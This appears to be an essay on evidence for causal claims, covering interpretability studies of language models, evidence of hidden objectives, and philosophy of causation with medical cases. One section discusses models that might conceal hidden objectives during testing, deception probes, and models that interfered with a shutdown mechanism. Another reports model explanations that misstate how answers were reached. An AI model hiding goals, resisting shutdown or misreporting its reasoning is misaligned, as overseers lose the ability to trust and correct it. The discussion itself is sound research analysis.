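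Patching can also put a network into a state it never reaches by itself. Some researchers argue that this can activate a dormant pathway, making a part of the network appear to carry information it doesn't normally use. Others reply that an explanation is still useful if it lets people predict and control the model. Both can be right, because being able to steer a model through a pathway doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

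Sun and Toneva ask only whether two models share a mechanism, without identifying it. They compare the models' internal activations while varying parts that seem irrelevant to the task. On the John and Mary task, their method gave high similarity scores within each of two model families and much lower scores between them, which agreed with earlier studies of the circuits. Williamson similarly requires researchers to establish that a mechanism exists, but not its details.

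### The comparison with medicine

Each of these interventions gives difference-making evidence about a part, since it shows whether the output changes when that part changes. The same experiment is also a mechanistic study of a larger question, such as why the riddle leads to the answer "Scar". Trials of mask-wearing played both roles in the review of mask mandates. Researchers infer a mechanism by combining many such results with what they know about how the parts connect.

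They can get some of that knowledge without intervening, by reading the network's *weights*, the fixed numbers that determine how strongly one part affects another. Ahmad and colleagues used the weights to predict which later parts would respond most strongly to the core neurons, and the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the measured one. But they couldn't predict whether a part would support the core neurons or oppose them, so they had to intervene to find out.

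Unlike doctors, who can observe a patient's outcome with a treatment or without it but not both, researchers can run a network on the same input with and without a neuron and observe both results. They don't need a control group or random assignment, because any difference between the two runs is caused by the change to the neuron. They can also record every activation, disable a suspected backup component and then restore the network exactly as it was.

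In medicine, researchers often can't rule out rival explanations because they can't observe or change enough. Méloux and colleagues could observe and change everything in their XOR network, yet tens of thousands of interpretations remained possible. Better access removes confounding, but researchers still have to choose which alternative value to compare a neuron's value with, and where to set the threshold between a 0 and a 1.

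Extrapolation also remains difficult, because a researcher can measure exactly what a group of neurons does on one question and still not know what it does on the next. Yavuz's capital-city neurons had nearly the same effect on new questions, while his *Lion King* neurons were among the groups that did very little outside their own question. He could tell them apart only by testing them on other questions.

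## How a language model adds, and what its correct answers leave open

Addition is a convenient test of how well researchers can trace a mechanism inside a language model, because they know several ways to add two numbers and can try every possible problem with small numbers. If a model answers 36 + 59 with 95, the answer alone doesn't show whether it added the ones and carried, as children learn to do at school, or used some other method.

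### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the total at about 92 from the rough size of the two numbers. The other uses only their last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the total ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

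This method needs no carrying. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate picks out the right one as long as it is off by less than 5. Here it is off by 3.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate Haiku's neurons using 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. They traced features rather than individual neurons because they thought neurons typically have several unrelated functions, a view Cammarata has since disputed. A person can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer. They then dropped the weak connections and grouped features with similar labels to produce a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

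For addition, the researchers could check their feature labels against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had mislabeled some features when relying on ordinary text. For example, they had thought that a feature for 6 + 9 detected any total ending in 5.

There is a mathematical reason for the model to have features for particular pairs. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the result is above zero. Let f(a, b) be that result when the model is adding a and b. Since a and b contribute separately,

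f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

A feature that detected every sum of 5 would be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the left side would be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So the model can't recognise a sum in one step. It first needs features for pairs such as 6 and 9, which amount to a memorised addition table.

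The diagram describes the second network, so the researchers tested the diagram by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 would give an answer ending in 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91, so the labels are only approximate.

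The 6 + 9 feature was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model can work out the year of a volume by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began, in this case 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

They also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process, so its explanation needn't match how it adds.

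The diagram leaves out much of the network, so the model might also have carried the 1 in some part that the researchers missed. The answer of 98 doesn't rule this out, because carrying also gives 98 for 39 + 59. Suppressing the last-digit features left the estimate of the total mostly intact, which is better evidence against carrying, because in the school method the tens depend on whether the ones add up to more than 9.

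Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that their published examples are successes. Even in these, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on, so it can't explain cases where that choice is the important step. Some of their checks on intermediate features had to succeed because of how the intervention works, so they rely most on changes in the model's final answer.

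### The Clock and the Pizza

Much smaller networks show how two methods can produce the same answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59. This is like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. The networks arranged the numbers around circles.

In the Clock method, the network adds the two numbers' angles. In the Pizza method, it finds the point inside the circle halfway between the two numbers and doubles that point's angle. On an ordinary clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 12:30. Doubling 12.5 gives 25, which is 1 o'clock.

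The methods give each possible answer c these scores, where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance from the centre to the point halfway between the two numbers. When the numbers are far apart on the circle, this factor makes every score smaller, but it doesn't change which answer scores highest unless it is zero.

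| Hours added | Angle between them | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 30° | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 150° | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza method fails for 1 and 7 because their halfway point is the centre of the clock, which is also the halfway point for 2 and 8, a pair with a different sum. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, so the factor is never zero and both formulas give the right answer for all 3,481 pairs. Someone who saw only the answers could test every possible input and still not know which method a network used.

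The methods do differ in their scores. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a network's score for the right answer varied for reasons other than the distance between the two numbers. The result was 0.17 for a network they identified as a Pizza and 0.85 for one they identified as a Clock.

The methods also fail in different ways. For numbers almost opposite each other on the circle, the Pizza's score can be as low as 0.027, so a small error elsewhere can change the answer. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings, so numbers almost opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and none for some distances between the numbers. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network got 100%.

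Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should pay more attention to such breakdowns, and that a sharp division between behavioural and mechanistic methods is misleading. Haiku's mistakes could similarly reveal how it adds. A person who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, but can't make that mistake with 42 + 13, which needs no carrying. A model that relies on a rough estimate could be off by ten on either sum.

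Researchers now disagree about whether Zhong and colleagues found two algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the same trained networks and found that the first layer of neurons in both used the Pizza's arrangement of points. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the groups of neurons they examined. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". But a network that received the two numbers side by side, uncombined, learned a different arrangement that needed four dimensions.

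*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly finds one general method in both networks, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how partial clues can together identify a number. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. On this account, each circle gives a rough clue about the total, and the network combines the clues.

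The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the networks' scores and breakdowns remain after the newer work, though they may be differences between two versions of one method. The networks are alike at the level of the Chinese remainder theorem, but someone who wants to know which sums a damaged network will get wrong still needs to tell them apart.

Even the account of the Pizza relied on inputs and outputs for one step. Zhong and colleagues examined the inside of the network, but they treated one layer as a black box. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, they listed that layer's output for every input to show that it doubles the angle.

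### Whether an explanation draws on the cause of the answer

Haiku's account of carrying shows that a model's explanation can be wrong, but not whether explanations in general use any information about what caused the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested this by supplying a known cause. A sentence before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions stated that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Each model answered every question with and without the sentence. A separate prompt then asked the model why it had chosen the wrong option.

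| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in choosing the named option (percentage points) | 68.3 | 63.8 | 65.0 |
| Explanations that gave the expert as a reason | 1.8% | 0.4% | 6.4% |

The sentence clearly influenced the answers, but the explanations rarely mentioned it. A model might invent a reason without using the expert's opinion, or it might use the opinion without mentioning it. The text would look the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh intervened inside the models. Each test had a control to check whether an effect depended on which option the expert had named.

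One test looked for a few components that carried most of the sentence's effect on the explanation. Some components stand out in any such test because the model needs them to write fluent text. The best components the test found had only 1.85 times the effect of similar components chosen at random, less than the minimum factor of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had required.

Another test copied activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained. This shifted the probabilities of the explanation's next word by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, whatever the expert had said in it.

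The main test used a direction in the model's activations that indicated which option the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh could find such directions reliably, with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97 on questions not used to fit them. But information can be present in a model without affecting its output. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the information along this direction had 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt. That was the largest effect in the study, and it clearly exceeded the effect of a random direction with similar statistical properties. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of that effect. Eftekharizadeh's rule required this share to be reliably below half, so the result failed the test. The effects in the two Qwen models were close to zero.

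A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one version of the test, which replaced the information instead of erasing it. But the replacement changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did, and about twelve times as much as the random one. It could have had a larger effect just because it was a larger change, as with Yavuz's neurons for capital cities.

Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these tests have "not established" that the explanations draw on the expert's opinion. The model might use the opinion through a part of the network that the tests missed, or through several positions in the text at once. The tests also targeted the place where the information was easiest to read, which may not be where the model uses it. An artificial sentence may affect a model differently from a bias acquired in training. On some questions, the model also had to explain a wrong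 option that it hadn't chosen.

The study's scale suggests that the explanations depend at least slightly on the expert's opinion. Its unit is the change in the next word's probabilities when the expert names a different option but the model's stated answer stays the same. The model might be responding to which option the expert named or to the expert now disagreeing with its answer, and the design can't separate these two possible causes.

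### Claims that something is absent

The clearest result in that study, that the expert's opinion changed the answers, came from comparing outputs. Behavioural tests are good at showing that a model does something, but less good at showing that it *lacks* some hidden property. AI laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks such properties.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same record as a model without one. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a particular capability, or to set limits on bias. They think ruling out a hidden objective requires evidence from inside the model, but say the methods for getting it aren't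 yet mature enough to be sufficient.

We can use the likelihood ratio from process tracing to see when their argument holds. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model has a hidden objective and that it doesn't. If a hidden objective would be visible in one test in a thousand, the chance that a model with one passes 3,000 tests cleanly is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Those clean results would lower the probability of a hidden objective from 50% to about 5%. But if the model recognises every test and always hides the objective, the results will be clean whether or not it has one, and the probability stays at 50%. So the argument is correct for perfect concealment and weaker for a model that sometimes makes mistakes. Nobody knows how often a hidden objective would be visible in tests.

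Looking inside the model doesn't remove this difficulty. A search that finds no hidden objective is reassuring only if it would probably have found one that was there. Researchers can estimate how likely a search is to succeed by planting objectives and asking others to find them. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind exercise in which teams with tools for examining the model did better than a team without access to the data. But methods that find planted objectives may still miss ones that arise by themselves in training.

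They also cite *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. In one set of tests, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, more than 90% of flagged responses would still be honest.

The error rate can also be much higher on different text. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two deception probes on honest responses that resembled deceptive ones. The probes often raised false alarms when the model was sarcastic, gave wrong answers as part of a game or translated somebody else's lie. They may have been detecting deception as a topic, or falsehood in general. Gupta and colleagues add that the internal feature that best predicts a behaviour may not be the one that best controls it.

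They propose matching each claim about a model to one of three levels of evidence.

| Level | What it shows | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model does something at a certain rate in a certain setting | Monitoring and further study |
| Functional | The behaviour has consistent effects, such as misleading people | Restrictions on use |
| Causal-mechanistic | Why the behaviour occurs | Safety claims that must hold in new conditions |

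The levels aren't a ranking. A researcher can identify the cause of a behaviour without showing that the behaviour harms anyone, and a regulator may not need to know the cause. For example, behavioural evidence shows that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow it. Some people took this as a sign of self-preservation, a claim about causes, but later work traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Researchers can test that explanation by rewriting the instructions, so causal evidence need not come from inside the model.

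Gupta and colleagues also consider the objection that demanding more evidence can delay action, as it did with tobacco. They reply that behavioural evidence can justify precautions before anyone knows the cause, as long as people don't overstate it. Even behavioural results need careful measurement. When they scored the same responses with different AI judges and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

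Seth and Sankarapu are right that a clean test record does little to rule out a capable and determined deceiver, but internal evidence is usually much narrower than the claims they want it to support. Lindsey and colleagues showed how one model, Haiku, adds two numbers. Studying Haiku could not have shown how Llama 3.1 8B adds. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* reports that Llama finds the month six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14 and turning that back into February. It represents the numbers on circles and seems to use the same addition machinery for several tasks.

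Behavioural tests also have an advantage over tracing, because they measure the combined effect of everything in the model. A researcher tracing the model might find a feature that promotes false statements and miss others that suppress them. Testing the whole model shows how often it makes false statements on the inputs tested. To learn whether that rate will hold on inputs the model does not classify as tests, researchers need to know whether it distinguishes tests from ordinary use and how that affects its output. They may have to look inside the model to find out.

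## Whether the two kinds of evidence support one causal claim or two

Testing a whole language model and tracing the features inside it often answer different questions about the same model. Philosophers disagree about whether these two kinds of evidence also support different causal claims. If "cause" means one thing to a statistician and another to a biochemist, a clinical trial and a cell experiment might each establish a separate claim, and neither could make up for the other's weaknesses. If the word has a single meaning, both studies can be evidence for or against the same claim.

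### Production and dependence

Hall thinks there are two causal relations. A later event *depends* on an earlier one if the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. The earlier event *produces* the later one if it helps to bring it about. Suzy's throw produces the window's breaking even when Billy is waiting with a rock of his own, although the breaking no longer depends on her throw. Hall's example of dependence without production is a case of what he calls *double prevention*.

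Suzy is flying a bomber towards its target in a war, with Billy as her escort. Hundreds of miles from her, Billy spots an enemy fighter and shoots it down. Suzy notices nothing and drops her bombs as planned. If Billy hadn't fired, the enemy pilot would have shot her down, so the bombing depends on Billy's shot. But nothing passes from his guns to her plane or her target, because he only stops the enemy pilot from preventing the bombing.

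According to Hall, production is *local*, meaning that an unbroken chain of events connects a cause to its effect. No such chain runs from Billy's shot to the bombing. We might try to build one from absences, such as the enemy pilot's failure to approach Suzy and to fire, but Hall replies that these absences may be in the wrong place. If Suzy would have swerved when the enemy attacked, the attack would have taken place in a part of the sky she never actually entered.

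Production is also *intrinsic*. Whether one event produced another depends only on the events in the process and the laws of nature. Suppose the enemy pilot was waiting for orders when Billy fired. If his commanders were going to tell him to attack the nearest target, the bombing depended on Billy's shot. If they were going to call him home, Suzy was never in danger and the shot made no difference to her. Billy's shot, the crash and Suzy's flight are the same in both versions. Only the commanders' plans differ, and they send neither order because they know their pilot is dead.

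Lastly, production is *transitive* (if a produces b and b produces c, then a produces c), but dependence need not be. For example, the enemy pilot's alarm clock woke him that morning. Without it he would have stayed in bed and Billy would have had nobody to shoot, so the shot depended on the alarm. The bombing depended on the shot, but it didn't depend on the alarm, because the pilot wouldn't have threatened the bomber if he had stayed in bed.

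Hall also proposes a definition of production, which he calls speculative. Of all the events happening at one moment before the bombing, it picks out the smallest set that would have been enough to bring the bombing about if nothing else had been happening. That set includes Suzy's flight but not Billy's shot, because she wouldn't need him if there were no enemies in the sky. Roughly, the events in such sets are the producers. The definition needs extra conditions when several sets would each have been enough, as when Billy has a rock ready.

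The two relations serve different purposes. People making decisions need to know about dependence. Hall imagines a poor player who cares only about the team winning. He might help to produce a victory by playing, but the team is certain to win if he stays on the bench, so he should stay there. Explanations use both relations. We describe Suzy's flight if someone asks what led up to the bombing, and we mention Billy if they ask why it succeeded when an enemy fighter was in the area.

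This doesn't prove that the word "cause" is ambiguous. Hall isn't sure whether he has found two concepts or two kinds of causation, and he borrows a comparison with the word "mother". The woman who supplied the egg, the woman who gave birth and the woman who raised the child are usually the same person, so we seldom ask which one we mean. He also admits that he has no strong argument for stopping at two, and other cases might split causation further.

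Production also isn't what most scientists mean by a mechanism. *Mechanisms revisited* (Woodward 2011) discusses the neurologist Jonathan Mink's account of how the brain starts a movement. Cells in one region, the substantia nigra, hold back the triggers for familiar movements such as raising an arm. The arm rises when cells in another region, the striatum, silence some of the cells holding back that trigger. The striatum prevents something that would have prevented the movement, as Billy did, so by Hall's test its activity doesn't produce the movement. Yet a description of the mechanism that left out the striatum would be badly incomplete.

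Hall considers a similar device, a unit that fires only when it receives two signals. Viewed from outside, both signals help produce the firing, but inside the unit one of them only blocks an inhibitor. Hall thinks either account of that signal's role can be right, depending on how finely we describe the unit. But then production is a poor basis for sorting evidence, because a drug might count as producing a recovery in a doctor's description and not in a cell biologist's, even if they agree on all the facts.

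### The sun's corona and Keys's diets

Asgari-Targhi and colleagues restated the distinction in 2026, calling mechanisms and difference-making two "facets" of causality. They pair difference-making with statistics and mechanisms with differential equations, and they think that scientists now rely too heavily on statistics and neglect differential equations.

One of their examples is the sun's outer atmosphere, the corona, which is at least a million degrees and far hotter than the layer below it. Astrophysicists have two main explanations. Magnetic field lines may release energy as they break and rejoin, or waves may carry energy up along them. A 2019 study of 48 magnetically active regions found that the hottest tended to have stronger magnetic flux, and to be places where magnetic field was emerging or cancelling out. Someone interested only in difference-makers might conclude that the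 breaking and rejoining of field lines explains all the heating. Some of the study's authors had also modelled the corona with equations such as

∂**B**/∂t = ∇ × (**v** × **B**) + **D**,

which gives the change in the magnetic field **B** as gas moves through it at velocity **v**, with **D** for losses. Their model included waves and turbulence, which the correlations had left out.

The example shows the value of the equations, but the mistake it illustrates is about difference-making. Asgari-Targhi and colleagues note that some regions without complex magnetic structures are hot, and that some regions with them are cooler. A better statistical study would have taken this into account. The equations and the statistics both help to answer the same question of what heats the corona.

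Their example from medicine has the same difficulty. The nutritionist Ancel Keys studied 12,763 middle-aged men in seven countries and found that deaths from heart disease correlated with saturated fat in the diet. Asgari-Targhi and colleagues say that he needed to ask how the body processes fat, and they prefer the laboratory work of John Yudkin, who blamed sugar. But they also cite difference-making evidence for Yudkin's view, a later analysis of Keys's data in which sugar correlated more closely with these deaths than saturated fat did. The case is also more disputed than they suggest, since health authorities still advise people to limit saturated fat.

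They add that finding a mechanism gives researchers "an independent way to check" whether an apparent difference-maker is real. I think this is correct, but it counts against a strict division of labour between the two kinds of evidence. If evidence about a mechanism can confirm that a cause makes a difference, it supports more than a separate claim about mechanisms.

### One meaning, two kinds of evidence

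In their 2007 paper, Russo and Williamson rejected causal pluralism, the view that there are several kinds or concepts of cause. Two kinds of evidence can support a single kind of claim, just as fingerprints and a witness can both help identify one burglar. Health scientists write that smoking causes lung cancer without saying which sense of "cause" they have in mind. Russo and Williamson also think a pluralist can't explain why scientists cite both kinds of evidence for a single claim. If the claim were about dependence, evidence of dependence should be enough, and if it were about production, evidence of a mechanism should be enough.

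Shan's *Some Reflections on Causation* likewise describes Evidential Pluralism as a theory with one concept of cause and several types of evidence for causation.

The argument from scientists' usage is weak. People also say "mother" without specifying which kind they mean, and Hall can explain why scientists rarely specify a kind of cause. Production and dependence usually occur together, and they separate only in unusual arrangements, such as when there is a backup cause. This also answers the challenge about evidence, because when two relations nearly always occur together, evidence of one is evidence of the other. A scientist can therefore sensibly cite both kinds of evidence without deciding which relation the claim describes.

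Hall denies that a single meaning is more likely to begin with. It makes sense to look for one first because that search is easier, but this doesn't make a single meaning more likely.

### Causal claims as a map of inferences

Russo and Williamson (2010), in *Epistemic Causality and Evidence-Based Medicine*, offer their own account of what a causal claim means. They reject the idea that causes are simply difference-makers, because a cause may make no difference if a backup would have produced the effect anyway. They also reject the idea that causes are simply whatever a mechanism links to an effect, because an absence, such as a missed dose of medicine, can be a cause without such a link.

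On their *epistemic theory*, "C causes E" is shorthand for a list of inferences we are entitled to make, not a description of a physical relation such as distance or gravitational attraction. We may predict E from C, change C to change E, or explain E by mentioning C. All our causal claims together form a map of such inferences. Some maps lead to more successful inferences than others, so the map isn't a matter of taste.

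The theory deals well with ordinary confounding. Smoking gives people yellow fingers and a cough, so yellow fingers are a fairly good sign that someone coughs. A map with an arrow from yellow fingers to coughing would allow that prediction, but it would also wrongly imply that cleaning the fingers treats the cough. A map with arrows from smoking to both allows the same prediction without implying this.

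Backups are a harder test. An arrow from Suzy's throw to the broken window gives the right explanation, but it wrongly suggests that stopping her would save the window. Adding Billy and his rock to the map corrects this. In the war story, we would add the enemy pilot and his orders. The completed maps support the right inferences, but these differ between the cases. Suzy's throw explains why the window broke but gives us no control over it. Billy's shot does give us control over the bombing, although no chain of events links the two. On this theory, the word "cause" covers both because the list of inferences can vary. A pluralist could accept both maps and say that they contain two kinds of arrow.

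We also naturally say that a treatment works *because* it removes a cause. On the epistemic theory, the causal claim is true because such inferences succeed, so it can't also explain their success. Russo and Williamson answer that mechanisms and difference-making explain the success, and so make causal claims true "only indirectly". Their answer is consistent, but it relies for much of the explanation on the two relations that the theory was meant to replace.

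Their main argument for the theory is that it fits medical practice. They say a difference-making theory can't explain why evidence of mechanisms remains important when there is strong evidence of difference-making. But evidence for something needn't be part of what that thing is. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from a shadow on an X-ray, though the shadow is only a sign of the disease. Someone who thinks that causes are just difference-makers can still want evidence of mechanisms because it helps to rule out confounding, which is also Williamson's main argument for requiring it.

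Shan also summarises an argument he has made with Samuel Taylor and Williamson that the epistemic theory is simpler than its rivals, because it doesn't have to define causation in terms of difference-making, mechanisms or both. This is doubtful, since Russo and Williamson admit that each causal claim stands for "a rather complicated list of inferences". The case for needing both kinds of evidence is better without the theory.

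### Doing without one of the relations

Another way to keep a single meaning is to say that only production is causation. Hall sees some truth in this, since people readily call Suzy's throw a cause of the broken window but are less sure whether Billy's shot caused the bombing. Still, if only producers were causes, forgetting to water the flowers could not cause their death.

Woodward considers a version of this view from Jonathan Waskan, who interprets "C causes E" as saying that some mechanism connects them. Woodward's counterexample is a pool player who puts blue chalk on a cue and strikes the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into a pocket. A little chalk passes from the cue to the cue ball and then to the eight ball. An unbroken physical process connects the chalk to the eight ball's fall, but the chalk isn't why it fell. To identify the part of the process that mattered, we have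 to ask what would have happened if that part had been different.

Woodward suggests that information about mechanisms is largely more detailed information about difference-making. Aspirin blocks two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, that help to make prostaglandins, which cause pain and swelling. The prostaglandin that COX-1 makes also protects the stomach. Each of these facts is about how changing one thing would change another. Together they suggest that a drug that blocked only COX-2 might relieve pain without upsetting the stomach, which nobody could have worked out from a trial of aspirin against a placebo. Companies developed such drugs, but Merck withdrew one of them, Vioxx, in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, through steps other than those described here.

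Woodward doesn't think everyday thinking about causes is entirely about differences. In 1992 the psychologists Anne Schlottmann and David Shanks showed people one object apparently colliding with another. They varied the delay before the second object moved, and whether it was more likely to move after a collision than without one. When people rated whether the first object *looked* as if it had made the second move, a delay lowered their ratings, but the difference in likelihood had no effect. When people judged whether collisions were *necessary* for the movement, that difference mattered much more than the delay.

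The psychologists had asked two different questions, so it isn't surprising that the answers differed, though the difference could still be a sign of two concepts. Woodward also points out that people normally expect the two judgements to agree. Some participants said they knew the collision was unnecessary, but it looked as if it should be necessary.

In *What is mechanistic evidence, and why do we need it*, Marchionni and Reijula (2018) apply a similar idea to public policy. They argue that mechanistic evidence is difference-making information about the parts of the pathway from a policy to its outcome, not a separate kind of evidence. One of their examples is the theory that broken windows and other signs of minor crime encourage serious crime. To test a policy based on it, researchers could have the police crack down on minor crime in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. To test the mechanism,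 they could randomly vary the visible signs of crime, which would also produce difference-making evidence.

They are right that the same methods can supply both kinds of evidence. But knowing the difference that each link makes isn't enough, as the enemy pilot's alarm clock shows. Let A be 1 if the alarm rings, F be 1 if Billy fires and B be 1 if the bombing succeeds. Then

F = A
B = 1 − A(1 − F).

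The alarm (A) makes a difference to whether Billy fires (F). When the alarm has rung, Billy's shot also makes a difference to the bombing (B), because the bombing fails without it. A researcher who tested these two links separately would confirm both, and might conclude that the alarm helped the bombing. But the bombing succeeds whether or not the alarm rings. The alarm puts the enemy pilot in a position to attack Suzy and also puts him in front of Billy's guns. The second effect cancels the first, which is called masking. To discover it, the researcher needs to know how all the links fit together, so "pathway" has to include every route from the cause to the effect.

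### Whether each method has its own concept

Cartwright (2016), in *Loose Talk Kills*, thinks there may be more than two concepts of cause. In her view, "cause" is a loose everyday word that scientists have to make precise before they can use it, and different methods correspond to different ways of making it precise. Researchers who establish a claim in one sense and then use it in another make an "inference by pun". Beach has a related worry about combining comparisons with tracing single cases.

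Cartwright's main example comes from the economists Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer, who wrote that good evaluations of aid programmes can guide organisations in other countries. She says this conflates three claims: that a programme worked somewhere, that it works widely, and that it will work in a particular new place. A randomised trial supports only the first without further assumptions.

Some of the computer methods she discusses search for causes using assumptions about them, such as *faithfulness*, roughly the assumption that a direct cause and its effect are always correlated. Suppose the benefit and harm of a heart-rhythm drug had cancelled exactly, and researchers had recorded only who took it and who died. A program that assumed faithfulness would find no causal link between the drug and death, even though the drug could have killed some patients and saved as many others. The two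 conclusions conflict only if we treat "no average effect" and "no effect on anyone" as the same claim.

Laboratory work on tar strengthened the epidemiology of smoking, which it could not have done if each method could support only claims that use its own concept of cause. Cartwright accepts that different methods often test the same claim, but says that connecting them takes a strong body of theory and results. For smoking, chemists and pathologists supplied much of that connection. Her warning applies more to fields such as development economics, where researchers often lack a well-tested theory that links one setting to another.

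### What each kind of evidence contributes

Shan separates what "cause" means from how people can establish a causal claim. Much of the dispute about production and dependence concerns meaning, and settling it would not tell a reviewer which studies to look for. Even if "cause" has only one meaning, "the heart-rhythm drugs encainide and flecainide cause deaths" can stand for several claims that need different evidence. The table uses this example.

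| Claim | Difference-making evidence | Mechanistic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some effect exists: the drugs kill some patients | Can establish this by comparing similar groups, but can miss effects that cancel | Makes confounding or chance less likely, but seldom rules out masking |
| Its average size: they add about five deaths per 100 patients | Measures it | Rarely gives a figure, but can show that a figure is too large |
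| How it comes about: they make dangerous circuits of electrical signals more likely | Can exclude some mechanisms, for example through the timing of deaths | Identifies the steps and how they fit together |
| What happened in this case: they killed a particular patient | Gives a range of probabilities | Looks for signs of one route or another |
| Whether it holds elsewhere: they would harm people with other heart conditions | Settles it if researchers repeat the comparison there | Shows which similarities between the groups matter |

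Both kinds of evidence contribute to the claim in every row, so they don't support two separate claims. The claims still differ from row to row, and evidence that establishes one may leave another open. For example, a trial that finds a higher average death rate among patients given the drugs also shows that the drugs kill some patients, but not how they do it.

The claim about a particular patient is where the difference between production and dependence matters most. In the final count from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 8.3% of patients on the two drugs died, compared with 3.5% on placebo. If the groups were otherwise alike, the share of deaths on the drugs that would not have happened on placebo was at least

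1 − 3.5/8.3 = 58%.

The drugs could have caused anywhere from 58% to 100% of the deaths among the patients who took them, because they may also have saved some patients who would have died on placebo. So we can't determine from the trial alone the exact probability that the drugs killed a particular patient who died.

Knowing how a patient died helps in judging whether the drugs caused the death. Abnormal heart rhythms killed 43 of the 755 patients on the drugs and 16 of the 743 on placebo. By the same calculation, at least 62% of those 43 would not have died that way without the drugs. For the three patients on the drugs who died of causes outside the heart, the same minimum is zero, because such deaths were no more common on the drugs than on placebo.

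All these percentages count deaths that *depended* on the drugs. Suppose a drug started a fatal rhythm in a patient who would otherwise have died of a blood clot an hour later. The percentages would leave out that death because the patient would have died anyway, even though the drug produced it. A doctor deciding what to prescribe can ignore the distinction, since the patient would have lived only an hour longer. But a court deciding who was responsible might have to establish whether the drug produced the death, and for that it would need evidence of what happened in that patient's heart.

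Mechanistic evidence can also help with the last claim in the table, whether an effect holds elsewhere. Marchionni and Reijula discuss the finding that people tend to stick with the default option, such as a pension plan that enrols them unless they object. People may want to avoid the effort of choosing, take the default as a recommendation, or see any change from it as a loss. A trial in one company could show that automatic enrolment raises saving without showing which explanation is right.

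The explanation matters when another employer wants to copy the plan. If people take the default as advice, it should work less well where staff distrust their employer. If they are avoiding effort, it may stop working for some of them once they have lived on less money for a while and decide they would rather spend more now. But Marchionni and Reijula point out that most details of a mechanism don't help with this. The employer needs to know only the details that could change the result, not, for example, the name of the bank that holds the savings.
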